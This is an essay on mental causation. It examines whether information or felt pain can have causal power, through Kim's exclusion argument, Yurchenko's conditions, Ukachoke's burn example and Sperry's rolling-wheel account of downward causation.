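# Mental causation and whether information must have causal power for a mind to act on its own states

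## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Mental causation occurs when a mental state, such as a pain, a belief or an intention, causes a bodily movement or another mental state. People take it for granted in everyday life. When someone whose sprained ankle hurts goes to the freezer for ice, the pain seems to be the cause. The effect can also be mental. A woman lies awake worrying that a remark she made to a colleague gave offence. She decides to stop dwelling on it and to plan Saturday's train journey instead. A few minutes later the worry has faded, and if asked why, she would mention her decision.

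Her worrying and her deciding that night both depend on activity in a great many neurons. Neurons fire because of the electrical charge across their membranes and the chemicals that other neurons release onto them. The difficulty is that a complete history of those charges and chemicals would seem to explain why one pattern of activity died down and another replaced it, without including the decision, as a decision, among the causes.

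An older version of the puzzle was about souls. René Descartes held that mind and body are different kinds of substance, and in 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him by letter how a soul that takes up no space could push anything. Few philosophers now believe in such souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts how the question shifted from substances to properties. Philosophers now ask whether, if the mind is physical, anything happens because of its *mental* features.

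### Events, properties and causes

An event is something that happens at a time. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher whose work has shaped much of this debate, identifies an event by three things: an object, a property the object has, and the time at which it has it. The woman's deciding at 11.02 is one event. An example of Donald Davidson's, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), shows why the property is needed. A metal ball spins on a hotplate and heats up at the same time. Both things happen in the same place, but only the heating warms the surrounding air.

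A property is a feature of a thing, usually one that other things can share. Only some of a cause's properties matter to a given effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a square paperweight drops into soft clay. Its shape accounts for the shape of the dent and its mass for the depth, but its colour makes no difference to the dent.

A causal relatum is anything that can be a cause or an effect. Most philosophers take causal relata to be events. But a plant may die because Anna did not water it, and her not watering it is hardly an event, so others prefer facts. People who build causal models prefer the values of variables. For example, the amount of novocaine a dental patient receives affects how much pain she feels. The choice matters here because information is hard to treat as an event and somewhat easier to treat as a fact or a variable.

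Supervenience is a relation between two families of properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes David Lewis's formula for it, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". A painting's colours and shapes, for example, cannot change unless something changes in its particles, so a forger who copied every particle would copy the colours and shapes too. Mental properties supervene on physical ones if two people alike in every physical respect must also be alike in what they think and feel. The converse need not hold, since two people might share a worry and differ in their neurons. Supervenience is not a kind of causation, because the particles fix the painting's colours at the same moment rather than producing them a moment later.

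A mental state's realiser is the particular physical state that constitutes it on a given occasion. The realiser of the woman's worry is whatever state of her neurons constitutes it that night. Similarly, a circuit diagram may label a box "amplifier" without specifying whether a valve or a transistor does the amplifying, and the realiser may be a valve in one radio and a transistor in another.

Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If this is true, then when someone reaches for a lamp, we could in principle trace the movement back through muscle, nerve and cortex and find a sufficient physical cause at each step. This form of closure allows the movement to have a non-physical cause as well, but some philosophers defend a stronger principle that rules this out.

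A thing is epiphenomenal if physical processes produce it and it has no effects of its own. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to turn the wheels. On a subtler version of the worry, now more common, the event of her deciding does have effects, but solely because of its electrical and chemical properties, so its being a decision matters as little as the colour of the paperweight. Kim's exclusion argument, that a sufficient physical cause leaves nothing for a distinct mental cause to contribute, tends to support this conclusion.

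### Type identity, token identity and the word "pattern"

The quickest way out of the problem is to say that the mental state and the physical state are the same thing. How much this solves depends on whether the identity is between types or tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* illustrates the distinction with a telegram that reads "love and love and love", which contains two words if we count types and five if we count tokens. The same distinction applies to mental states.

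According to token identity, each occurrence of a mental state is some neural event. The woman's decision at 11.02 is a burst of activity in certain cells, so if the burst shifted her attention, the decision shifted her attention. But the burst has several properties. It consists of these cells firing at these rates, and it is a decision to stop worrying. Token identity leaves open whether those properties are the same, and so it leaves open which of them mattered to the shift in her attention.

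Type identity is the much stronger claim that each kind of mental state is a kind of neural state, in the way that lightning is a kind of electric discharge. If a mental property M and a neural property P are the same property, whatever happens because of P happens because of M, just as a fire put out by water is put out by H₂O. Full type identity therefore removes the competition between mental and physical causes, because M and P are a single cause.

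The identity theory implies that pain, for example, is one kind of neural state in everything that feels it. But a cat's nervous system differs from a human's, and an octopus's differs much more. Most functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, conclude that one mental type corresponds to many physical types; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes the correlation as "one-many". An identity theorist can respond, as Kim and others did, by matching pain-in-humans, pain-in-cats and so on each to its own neural type. Pain is then no longer a single kind of thing, which some people find harder to accept than the original puzzle.

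The same problem can arise within a single brain. Neuroscientists often describe a mental state as a pattern of neural activity, and "pattern" can mean at least three things. It may mean a dated occurrence, such as particular cells firing at 11.02. It may mean a repeatable type defined by exactly which cells fire. Or it may mean an organisation that different cells could have, as two hedges can both be cut in the shape of a peacock though none of their twigs match.

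Suppose a pattern consists of exactly two of four neurons firing, which can happen in six ways, and a fifth neuron fires whenever it receives two signals. On one occasion neurons A and C fire, which is enough to make the fifth fire. If the mental state M is the firing of A and C, there is no competing cause. But if M is the pattern of exactly two neurons firing, it is a different property from the firing of A and C, and we can ask what M contributed. The firing of A and C was sufficient by itself, but B and D would have had the same effect, which suggests that what mattered was that two neurons fired. Token identity holds throughout this example but doesn't settle the question.

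### Three senses of information

Many people use "information" to mean something close to an organisation that stays the same while its carriers change, which is how the word enters the debate. But it has several meanings, and Keith Farnsworth, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, calls it one of the most overworked terms in science. His *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* (2025) distinguishes statistical relations, physical pattern and knowledge about things.

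Statistical information goes back to the engineer Claude Shannon, whose theory measures how well a signal gets through a noisy channel. The basic quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a researcher samples 100 moments of the woman's evening and records whether she is worrying (X) and whether a certain group of cells is active (Y). At 40 moments she is worrying and the cells are active, and at 40 she is calm and they are quiet. At 10 she is worrying while they are quiet, and at the other 10 she is calm while they are active. She is worrying at half of the moments, so H(X) is 1 bit. The probability that she is worrying is 0.8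 when the cells are active and 0.2 when they are quiet, so H(X|Y) is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.28 bits.

That figure would be the same if the cells produced the worry, if the worry drove the cells, or if a surge of adrenaline drove both. Mutual information is symmetrical, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it cannot show which way an influence runs. It can also miss an influence. Some staircase lights have a switch at the top and another at the bottom. If each switch is as likely to be up as down, the position of one gives zero bits of information about whether the light is on, even though flipping either switch always changes the light. Sergey Yurchenko, a theorist of causation in biology, makes this point with an equivalent logic gate in the preprint *Causation, Information, and Synergy in the Multiscale Brain Hierarchy* (2025).

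Physical pattern is the way matter or energy is arranged, such as the sequence of bases in a strand of DNA or the distribution of light across a retina. Farnsworth insists that such patterns are physical and that statistical information is only a metric, a number that describes relations among them. In the woman's case, the physical pattern is the arrangement of firing.

Semantic content is what a state is about. The content of her worry is that the colleague took offence, which may be false. Scholars disagree about whether false content counts as information. The logicians Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap counted it as information in 1952. The philosopher Luciano Floridi reserves the term for what is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, and Farnsworth follows Floridi. For a theory of minds it seems better to side with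 Bar-Hillel and Carnap, at least about content, because a groundless worry can keep people awake just as a justified one can.

The claim that information causes things is close to a truism if "information" means arrangement, since a key with different teeth would not turn the lock. If it means a quantity, such as 0.28 bits, the claim is close to nonsense, because a quantity does not push anything. The dispute is about whether information in the sense of content can be a cause, and the objections to counting it as one are serious. Farnsworth adds that "cause" is ambiguous too. It may refer to a physical force at work under constraints, a logical relation within a control system, or a regularity that an observer infers from data.

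### Yurchenko's two conditions

Yurchenko argues in a 2025 preprint that if consciousness emerges from the brain and is informational, mental causation is admissible only if downward causation is possible and "information has causal power beyond that provided by matter."

Downward causation is a whole, or a higher level of organisation, causally affecting its own parts. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed something like this for the brain, with conscious patterns shaping the flow of excitation among the cells that generate them. Yurchenko seems to reason that a conscious state belongs to the whole brain, so it can alter the firing of particular cells only if the whole can influence its parts. But the whole brain might do this merely as a mass of tissue. For the mind to act, the information that makes it up has to act, which is apparently why he adds this as a second condition. He thinks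 neither condition holds. On his account, causal chains run within one spatial scale and never across scales, and conscious states "passively emerge" from brain states.

The two conditions depend heavily on the "if" that introduces them. Someone who accepts token identity can reply that the decision is a neural event, which acts with the powers matter gives it and needs no others. The second condition is a problem for people who take the mental state to be something more than its carriers, as the two-out-of-four organisation was.

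Its wording has also changed. In *Is information the other face of causation in biological systems?* (*BioSystems*, 2023), Yurchenko wrote that downward causation could account for mental causation "only on the condition that information might have causal power". This version omits the phrase about going beyond matter, and much depends on whether it is included.

### Two ambiguities

Information may have causal power in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, information has causal power if the effect would have been different had the information been different. A key's shape has causal power in this sense, although it exerts no force beyond that of the metal. In the strong sense, information has causal power beyond what matter supplies. Yurchenko cites Sara Walker and Paul Davies for a view of this kind, that life may have begun when information gained direct causal power over the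 matter that carries it. The strong sense is hard to reconcile with causal closure, because if the physical causes are already sufficient, an additional power would be redundant unless it overrode them.

People easily shift between the two readings. *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, a recent neuroscientific defence of the idea, treats information as non-material and without force, yet as indispensable for starting and structuring causal chains. On this account, physical systems do all the mechanistic work, but only when the relevant information is present. The claim is weak and probably true if "information" means the arrangement of the physical system. If it means something further that must be present alongside that arrangement, the claim is strong, but it is unclear what the further thing does.

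Sceptics also slide between the strong and weak readings. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) sets out what Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober have called the "master argument for epiphenomenalism". Any instance of a mental property M has a physical base P. M appears to have no causal powers beyond those of P. Therefore M is inert. The last step works only on the strong reading, where contributing something means adding something. On the weak reading, M might add no power and still be what the effect depends on. Sceptics can reply that perhaps the effect depends on M only because M depends on P, in which case M itself contributes nothing. That is a real objection, but it needs a separate argument, which the master argument does not provide.

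The other ambiguity concerns time. A mind may act on its state at the same moment or on a later one. On the later reading, the decision at 11.02 helps to bring about a calmer state at 11.05. On the same-moment reading, the decision as a whole governs, at 11.02, the cells whose firing makes it up. *How causal is “circular causality”?* similarly distinguishes ordinary large-scale causation, as when a stone breaks a window and so disrupts molecular bonds in the glass, from a whole acting on the constituents that realise it. The usual scientific assumption that causes come before their effects counts against the same-moment version, and so does the point about the painting. The fact that two of the four neurons fire holds because A and C fire, so it would be odd to add that this fact makes A fire.

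Yurchenko's axioms rule out the same-moment reading. He defines an event as the instantaneous state of a system, and he assumes that simultaneous events do not affect one another and that no event causes itself. What people call a loop is then a sequence of distinct events. For example, worry at 11.00 quickens a woman's heart, she notices her heart at 11.01, and this leads to a new bout of worry at 11.02. His preprint *Time, Entropy, Coarse-Graining, Causality, and Life* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which a belief cannot cause an action unless someone restates it as an instantaneous state of a physical system. Part of his verdict against mental causation therefore comes from how he defines a cause, and a reader who thinks of causes as facts or variables need not accept that part.

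The later reading avoids most of this, though "later" can mean later within the same decision. Deciding takes far longer than a single neuron's spike, which lasts about a millisecond, so cells that fire early in a decision can affect cells that fire late in it. As Yurchenko defines events, this is a succession of brain states in which earlier ones act on later ones, rather than the decision acting on itself, and no whole has to act on the parts that compose it at that moment.

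## Pain after a burn: the argument that the physical cause is enough

If a mental state can act only on what comes after it, the order of events matters, and physiologists know that order fairly well for a burn. In *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, the neurologist Chirapat Ukachoke works through the example of a jug of hot water spilling onto a person's foot.

### From the skin to the spoken report

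Nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage, turn the heat into electrical impulses, which run up the leg to the spinal cord. Some impulses travel back to the skin along side branches and release chemicals there that widen the blood vessels, so the foot goes red and swells. In the spinal cord, the impulses excite a second set of neurons. Some of these act through short connecting cells on the motor neurons of the leg, and the foot jerks away in a response called the spinal withdrawal reflex.

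Other signals cross the cord and travel up several tracts to the brain. One tract leads through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, where processing gives the pain its location, strength and burning quality. Others reach the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex and make the experience unpleasant. Signals to the brainstem and hypothalamus make the person blink, grimace, cry out and turn her head towards the foot, and raise her heart rate and blood pressure. On Ukachoke's account, she feels pain only when activity across the main pain areas becomes integrated, by a mechanism that nobody has yet identified. After that she can compare the pain with other burns, remember it, and say that it burns.

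Ukachoke then applies the principle that a cause must come before its effect, so the felt pain does not cause the redness, the jerk of the foot, the first cry, the turn of the head or the initial jump in heart rate. This contradicts the common view that she pulled her foot away because it hurt. He allows that the pain might affect the later course of her racing heart, since that goes on for some time.

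However, the order of events can only rule causes out. The pain came before the words "it burns", but so did the activity in the pain areas, and perhaps that activity was enough to cause the words.

### Kim's argument in two stages

Kim argues in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that the physical cause is enough. In the burn example, M is the felt pain and M* is a later mental state, the wish to cool the foot. P and P* are the neural states on which M and M* supervene, which he calls their physical bases.

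The first stage goes from the pain to the wish:

1. Suppose that the pain, M, causes the wish, M* (mental causation).
2. The wish has a physical base, P*. Given P*, the wish must occur, whatever happened beforehand (supervenience).
3. The wish therefore seems to owe its existence both to the earlier pain and to its present base.
4. The way to reconcile the two is to say that the pain causes the wish by causing P*. In general, to cause a supervenient property one must cause its base, just as the only way to relieve a headache is to change the state of the brain.

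The second stage goes from the pain to the physical effect:

5. The pain has a physical base of its own, P. P is sufficient for the pain, and the pain by supposition is sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*.
6. The pain and P are distinct (irreducibility).
7. P* now has two sufficient causes at the same time. But an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at that time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination, in which independent causes each suffice (exclusion).
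8. So either the pain or P is not a cause of P*. If we discard P, a physical event is left with only a mental cause. But a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time (causal closure), so P comes back in. We must therefore discard the pain.

This leaves a single causal process, from P to P*. The wish still reliably follows the pain, but Kim compares the two to successive shadows cast by a moving car, which do not cause one another. The same reasoning applies to the movements that take her to the cold tap, if P* stands for the muscle contractions.

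### Who rejects which premise

Epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion, since they reject only the opening supposition that the pain causes anything. Identity theorists and other reductionists reject irreducibility. Supervenience has fewer opponents. Emergentists think that complex wholes acquire new properties, and some deny that these properties supervene on anything at a lower level, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*.

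Dualists who believe that mind and body interact reject causal closure, as do many emergentists, who believe in downward causation. Its defenders often appeal to the conservation of energy, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total, a possibility that C. D. Broad raised in 1925. The better argument is that physicists have explained a great many events and have never needed a mental cause to fill a gap. That is good inductive evidence, though nobody has traced every step from a scalded foot to a spoken sentence. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that explanations citing pains and beliefs are so well entrenched that if closure conflicts with them, we should give up closure.

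Philosophers who reject exclusion but keep the other premises call themselves compatibilists, a term Terence Horgan coined. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) describes the problem as finding a principled reason to reject one of the inconsistent claims, and examines the prospects for rejecting exclusion.

The third step, where the wish seems to have two rival sources, is also disputed. *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?* (Campbell 2015) denies that an earlier cause and a present base are in tension. A person's present weight, for example, can be due both to last month's dinners and to the atoms now in their body. But Kim does not need the tension. He can support the first stage with the principle that one causes a supervenient property by causing its base, which even some of his critics accept.

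### Pain as its own realiser

Kim's preferred solution is to deny that the pain and P are distinct. He defines pain through its causal role: to be in pain is to be in some state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes winces, groans and a desire for relief. Scientists then look for the state that plays this role in humans. If they find it, this person's pain on this occasion is her being in that state, and the pain has all the effects of that state. Kim accepts the consequence already mentioned, that pain is then no longer a single kind of thing.

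But he does not think the method works for the way pain feels. He argues that two people's states might have the same causes and effects and yet feel different, so a description of the causal role leaves the feeling out. He is more hopeful about beliefs and other cognitive states. If the wish to cool the foot is one of these, the odd result is that the wish can send her to the tap but the burning quality of the pain can have no effect.

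Other philosophers accept type identity, on which the feeling is a neural state and is not defined by its causal role. Kim replies that there is no visible reason to believe such identities. That seems too quick, because anyone who accepts closure and exclusion, and is also confident that pain makes people do things, can keep all three beliefs by accepting the identity. Whether that is a good enough reason to accept it depends on how confident they are that pain does anything.

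### Two sufficient causes

The pain and P might instead be distinct causes, each sufficient for the effect, as when a barn burns down because lightning strikes it just as someone drops a match in the straw. Kim objects that such coincidences are rare, whereas people act on pains and wishes all the time. He also objects that once there is a sufficient cause, a further one is superfluous.

Kim's earlier book, *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), raises a more technical objection. If the pain were sufficient in its own right to cause P*, a later physical event, it would do so even in a world without P, the pain's physical base. P* would then have no physical cause, which would violate closure. Block's *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003) denies that this follows. Cain strangled Abel, and the strangling involved particular molecules. Had both men eaten the same kinds of food for ten years but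 different individual molecules of it, the strangling would still have killed Abel, through other molecules. Likewise, without P, the pain might have had a slightly different physical base, which would have caused what followed, so closure would still hold.

Barry Loewer, a philosopher of science, accepts that P and the pain both cause the effect, and thinks this is harmless. Kim answers that human agency requires causes that *produce* their effects by pushing, pulling or passing something on. On this view, if P has already produced the whole effect, the pain has nothing left to contribute. Block thinks this picture is misleading, because if there are causal laws at several levels, each specifying a sufficient condition, a cause at one level doesn't leave less for a cause at another level to do.

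The philosopher Andrew Russo argues against the demand that a cause produce its effect. Mental events lead to movement partly by removing obstacles to it. In a resting muscle, for example, one protein blocks the sites where another would grip and pull. The nerve signal leads to the release of calcium, which removes the block, and the muscle contracts using energy it had already stored. Because the signal only removes a block, nothing passes all the way from signal to movement. Russo concludes that mental causation is not productive. But then P does not produce the movement either, since it acts through the same muscles. The demand for production rules out the neurons as well as the pain, so it cannot show that the pain in particular is idle.

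### Causes that cannot come apart

Karen Bennett agrees with Kim that the pain and P do not overdetermine anything, but she denies that this rules one of them out as a cause. She argued in 2003 that an effect is overdetermined only if each cause would have produced it without the other. When Billy and Suzy both throw stones and break a window, for example, Billy's stone would have broken it without Suzy's, and Suzy's would have broken it without Billy's.

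A physicalist who thinks that P guarantees the pain will deny that P could have occurred without it. On this view, the claim that the person would still have gone to the tap if P had occurred without the pain describes nothing that could happen. One might define P more narrowly, as the firing of certain cells apart from the surrounding activity that makes it a pain. P could then occur without the pain, but there is no reason to think she would still have gone to the tap, because the surrounding activity would be missing too. Either way, the case differs from the stones, and the charge of coincidence fails, as it would for a boxer's knuckles and fist hitting a punchbag together.

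Kim replies that the exclusion principle applies above all to dependent causes, and that something that necessarily accompanies a cause may still do nothing itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from Dwayne Moore that the more firmly a compatibilist insists that the effect needs the pain, the harder it becomes to call P sufficient by itself. Bennett's reply also depends on P guaranteeing the pain, so it is unavailable to anyone who thinks that a body could have all the same neural activity and feel nothing. Bennett herself says that her reply defends physicalists but leaves dualists in trouble.

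Some physicalists go further and say that the pain shares its causal powers with P. On Jessica Wilson's account, the powers of a higher-level property are a proper subset of its realiser's. Pain can make someone wince. Its neural realiser can do that too, and can also tip a very sensitive scale. The wince comes from a single power that belongs to both. Sydney Shoemaker compares this to a salvo of shots in which one bullet strikes and kills Smith. The salvo does not stop that bullet from being the cause of his death. Paul Audi objects that if both properties confer the power on the same occasion, we have counted it twice. *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* (Bennett, 2024) compares this approach with a related one and argues that its virtues come with drawbacks.

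I think Bennett's test shows that the comparison with lightning and matches fails. But it does not explain what the pain contributes, which was Kim's other worry.

### Do causal powers drain away?

Block's more aggressive reply is that the exclusion argument proves far too much. The pain supervenes on neural activity, neural activity on the biochemistry of the brain, the biochemistry on its atomic physics, and the atomic physics on the properties of elementary particles. If a sufficient cause at one level excludes causes at the level above, then neurons have no causal powers, and neither do molecules. Thomas Bontly similarly argues that, on Kim's position, only the properties of fundamental particles have any effects.

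Physics may have no bottom level. Block cites the physicist Hans Dehmelt's suggestion that particles might be made of smaller and smaller constituents without end. In that case, the exclusion principle would imply that every cause loses its powers to something lower, so nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since physicists have not settled whether there is a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever kills anyone. Nobody should accept this defence, and Block concludes that the exclusion principle is at fault.

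Kim's answer depends on distinguishing the levels of things from the orders of a single thing's properties. A person is at a higher level than her cells, which are at a higher level than her molecules. Being in pain is a second-order property, that of having some property that plays the pain role. The neural property that plays this role is first-order, and the same person has both. The competition in Kim's argument is between properties of different orders, so the argument does not imply that larger things lose causal power to smaller ones. A person's weight can still bend a floorboard that no single cell of hers could bend.

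Block grants that this stops causal powers from draining from people to their cells. But a single brain has neurological, biochemical and atomic properties, and powers could still drain from each of these to the next. To prevent this, Kim appeals to micro-based properties, such as the property of having parts of certain kinds in a certain arrangement. Such a property is identical with the arrangement, as being water is identical with being H₂O, and a property can't lose its powers to itself.

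Block objects that many respectable properties have more than one such arrangement. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, yet both are rigid, and the law that explains why leaning makes a moving bicycle turn applies to both kinds of rigid body. Kim tends to split such properties, as geologists did with jade when they found that it is two different minerals. Block asks why we should split rigidity when a single law covers both cases.

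A nociceptor fires when ions cross its membrane, and different ions cross each time. Nobody doubts that its firing helps to make the foot jerk. Kim can preserve the effects of each particular firing by identifying it with the movement of those ions. But firing as a repeatable type can be realised in as many ways as anyone has claimed for pain, so his argument appears to threaten its effects too. Kim could answer that biologists can define firing by what it does, whereas the feel of a burn cannot be defined that way. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the argument a great deal, because the argument then threatens only feelings and leaves beliefs, wishes and patterns of neural activity with their effects.

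Some philosophers are not persuaded by the drainage objection. Louise Antony argues that metaphysics might force us to revise what we say about the causal powers of biological and geological properties. Kim adds that the interesting question was always *how* a mental property could have effects when the physical property that realises it seems to be enough to produce them. Pointing out that rigidity is in the same position, he says, does not answer that question.

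### Pain as a supplier of information

Ukachoke answers the "how" question by saying that felt pain supplies information while the neurons do all the mechanical work. He divides what the person does after the pain begins into activities that involve how the pain feels, such as remembering it or reporting that it burns, and activities that do not obviously involve the feeling, such as inspecting the foot or planning to avoid another accident. He says the second kind might go on without any felt pain, since engineers can build robots that respond sensibly to damage.

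Ukachoke thinks the physical cause could not produce the person's report of pain without the felt pain. For her to report burning rather than stabbing, the circuits behind her speech must receive information about what the pain was like. Except in hallucinations and similar disorders, a nervous system does not normally generate information about something that has not occurred in it, so he concludes that this information depends on the felt pain. He also considers whether signals from the burned foot might go straight to those circuits. Each circuit would then need its own pain-generating system, and all of them would have to generate the same pain, which he finds wasteful and unsupported by evidence.

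Much of this argument depends on what Ukachoke means by "information". He defines it as a non-material entity consisting of "physically transmittable and causally effective content". On this definition, showing that pain supplies information also shows that it supplies something with effects. But the dispute is about whether the content itself can have effects, as opposed to the spikes that carry it, and a definition can't settle that. Elsewhere Ukachoke calls information a physical entity, which would help with causal closure but is hard to reconcile with "non-material".

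His counterfactual claims are more plausible, but they fall short because an epiphenomenalist can accept them. Take the claim that, had she felt no pain, she would not have said "it burns". On the epiphenomenalist view, one neural system generates both the felt pain and a neural signal, and only the signal leads to the words. Without the pain, the system would have been in a different state and sent a different signal, so the counterfactual can be true even though the pain does nothing. The same goes for the match between the pain's quality and the report, since a system that generates a stabbing pain also sends a different signal. Ukachoke's argument about waste counts against many separate pain generators, but the epiphenomenalist needs only one.

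A stricter test is whether she would have spoken without the pain if everything physical had stayed the same. Given causal closure, it seems she would have. Ernest LePore and Loewer reply that this test is too strict, because it can also rule out the physical state as a cause. If she had been in the same pain with a different neural base, she would probably still have said that it burns. On some theories, which treat causes as difference-makers, causation requires only the looser test, which doesn't hold the physical facts fixed. But sceptics can still complain that the pain matters only through the physical state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a property to a freeloader.

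Ukachoke argues against epiphenomenalists that a pain with no effects cannot cause anyone to experience it, so the inert pain they describe is not the pain we feel. This assumes that a pain causes the experience of it as a later event. An epiphenomenalist will say that to have the pain just is to experience it, and I think most people would agree. Ukachoke's stronger point is that epiphenomenalists struggle to explain how we know about our own pains. On their view, a burned person who says that her pain burns is right, but the pain has no part in causing her to say so.

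He also mentions, without committing himself to it, the simpler possibility that the pain is identical with the information about it, where "information" means a physical pattern in her neurons. If so, her pain did help to cause her words, in the way Kim would allow, because it was the same thing as their physical cause.

Even then, the effects Ukachoke feels able to claim for felt pain are mostly thoughts and reports about it. He leaves open how far the feeling influences actions like planning to avoid another accident, and running cold water over the foot is closer to that kind of action.

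## A rolling wheel: downward causation as the proposed remedy

The neurobiologist Roger Sperry thought that science could treat pain as a genuine cause without bringing back the soul. The idea came to him in the spring of 1964, while he was preparing a lecture on the evolution of the brain. He wanted to describe how large structures govern the smaller ones inside them. For example, a molecule carries its atoms along as it moves, and a swimming single-celled organism does the same with its molecules. When he extended the series to the brain, he concluded that conscious states must govern the nerve cells that produce them.

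In *Mind-Brain Interaction* (1980), Sperry recalls that neuroscientists then regarded this as heresy. At a conference in the Vatican that autumn, the neurophysiologist John Eccles said that he and his colleagues "simply have no use for consciousness" in explaining how the nervous system works. Sperry published the opposite view the following year.

### Sperry's wheel

Sperry's best-known illustration is a wheel rolling downhill. Its atoms and molecules go where the wheel goes, whatever path each would have taken alone, and he describes them as "caught up and overpowered" by the properties of the whole.

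Consider one molecule on the rim. If the wheel has radius r and has turned through an angle θ since the molecule last touched the ground, the molecule's position is

x = r(θ − sin θ), y = r(1 − cos θ)

where x is the distance it has travelled along the slope and y is its height above it. The molecule moves in a series of arches. It stops for an instant each time it touches the ground, and at the top of each arch it moves twice as fast as the wheel's centre. The formula contains only the wheel's radius and the angle it has turned through, so facts about the wheel are enough to predict the molecule's path. Sperry compares the rolling to a train of thought, which he believes determines when and where neurons fire in much the same way.

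But the forces on the molecule come from gravity and, through chemical bonds, from the molecules next to it. If someone shoves the hub of a steel wheel, the shove spreads through the metal at about five kilometres a second, so a molecule thirty centimetres away does not respond for about sixty millionths of a second. The wheel as a whole never pushes the molecule. The wheel's shape matters, since the same molecules cast as a cube would not roll. But anyone who knew the position, velocity and bonds of every molecule would already know that they formed a wheel, and few people would object to saying that the rolling just is their joint movement.

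Sperry (1975), in *Mental Phenomena as Causal Determinants in Brain Functions*, describes rats in which surgeons had rerouted the nerves of the left hind foot to the right one. When such a rat had a sore on its right foot, it held up the left. If it knocked the sore, it squeaked and licked the numb left foot, or the stump if it had chewed that foot off. Sperry claims that the pain itself, rather than the nerve impulses, causes the licking, and that the pain is not identical to the neural events that compose it.

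However, the rat's behaviour fits the rival view just as well. Impulses from the sore travel along nerves that originally served the left foot, so they reach circuits that deal with the left foot, and those circuits could direct the licking whether or not the pain did anything. Sperry more or less accepts this. He says that his theory cannot be tested directly by experiment, and that scientists had long attributed the apparent effects of consciousness to its neural correlates. His case therefore depends on the comparison with wheels and molecules, but he denies that pain has the kind of identity with its underlying physical processes that makes the wheel easy to understand.

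In the classroom, Sperry preferred the example of a television set. Someone with complete knowledge of electronics could build and repair the set but could not explain why Mary struck John on channel 4. Yet Sperry says the programme controls the flow of electrons at every instant. The example is persuasive about explanation but weaker about causes, because the programme reaches the set as an electrical signal, and the signal and the circuits are enough to produce the picture. Electronics does not explain why the signal had that form, because the reason lies in a studio. Sperry admits that the comparison breaks down here, since a brain largely writes its own programmes.

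### The jaws of ants and termites

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its current name in *'Downward Causation' in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974), although the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Downward Causation*, traces the term to Sperry. Campbell's example was the jaws of worker ants and termites, which suit carrying seeds or gnawing wood so well that an engineer could hardly improve on them.

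The insect's DNA specifies the proteins that build its jaw. This explains the jaw from below, but not why the insect has that DNA. Counterbalance's *Downward Causation*, a lecture on the example, gives a rough figure of 10²⁰⁰ for the number of proteins that chemistry allows, and only a minute fraction of these exist. Those that build good jaws exist because insects with good jaws fared better in their surroundings. The fate of whole organisms therefore helps to explain which molecules exist, and selection has this effect without interfering with any law of chemistry.

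This seems right, but it is a more modest claim than Sperry's, and Hodgson calls it the weaker formulation. A termite's jaws affect whether its colony raises young that carry similar DNA, but they do not change the termite's own DNA. The whole therefore acts on copies of its parts, in other bodies, a generation or more later.

### A physical mind with work to do

Downward causation appealed to people who disliked both dualism and the materialism of the 1960s. Dualists could say that the mind does things, but they still had to answer Elisabeth's question to Descartes about how an immaterial mind could move a body. Materialists avoided that question, often by treating experience as having no effects. Sperry proposed that the mind could not exist apart from a working brain but had "a position of top command" within it.

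Sperry insisted that his view was not dualism. He said that mental states consist of physiological elements and are irreducible only in the sense that a building is. An earthquake can destroy a building even if every brick survives. He was therefore dismayed when Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper used very similar ideas in 1977 to argue for a mind distinct from the brain.

Most physicalists could accept irreducibility in this sense, but it is difficult to reconcile with Sperry's talk of overpowering. He also says that mental forces "do not violate, disturb or intervene in neuronal activity". If so, each neuron fires just as its chemistry and inputs determine, and it is hard to see what the thought has overpowered. If a thought could make a neuron fire when its chemistry and inputs alone would not, physiologists should be able to find such neurons, and Sperry did not expect them to.

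### At the same moment or later

Kim, too, distinguishes a whole that acts on its parts at the same moment from one that acts on them later. Sperry's remark that the programme controls the electrons "at each instant" suggests that he meant the first kind.

That version risks being circular. Craver and Bechtel (2007) set out Kim's reasoning in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*. A thing can use the powers that a property gives it only if it already has the property. Suppose that a molecule's motion at noon helps to make the wheel roll at noon, and that the rolling at noon causes the molecule to have that motion. Then the molecule cannot have the motion until the wheel rolls, and the wheel cannot roll until the molecule has the motion, so neither can happen.

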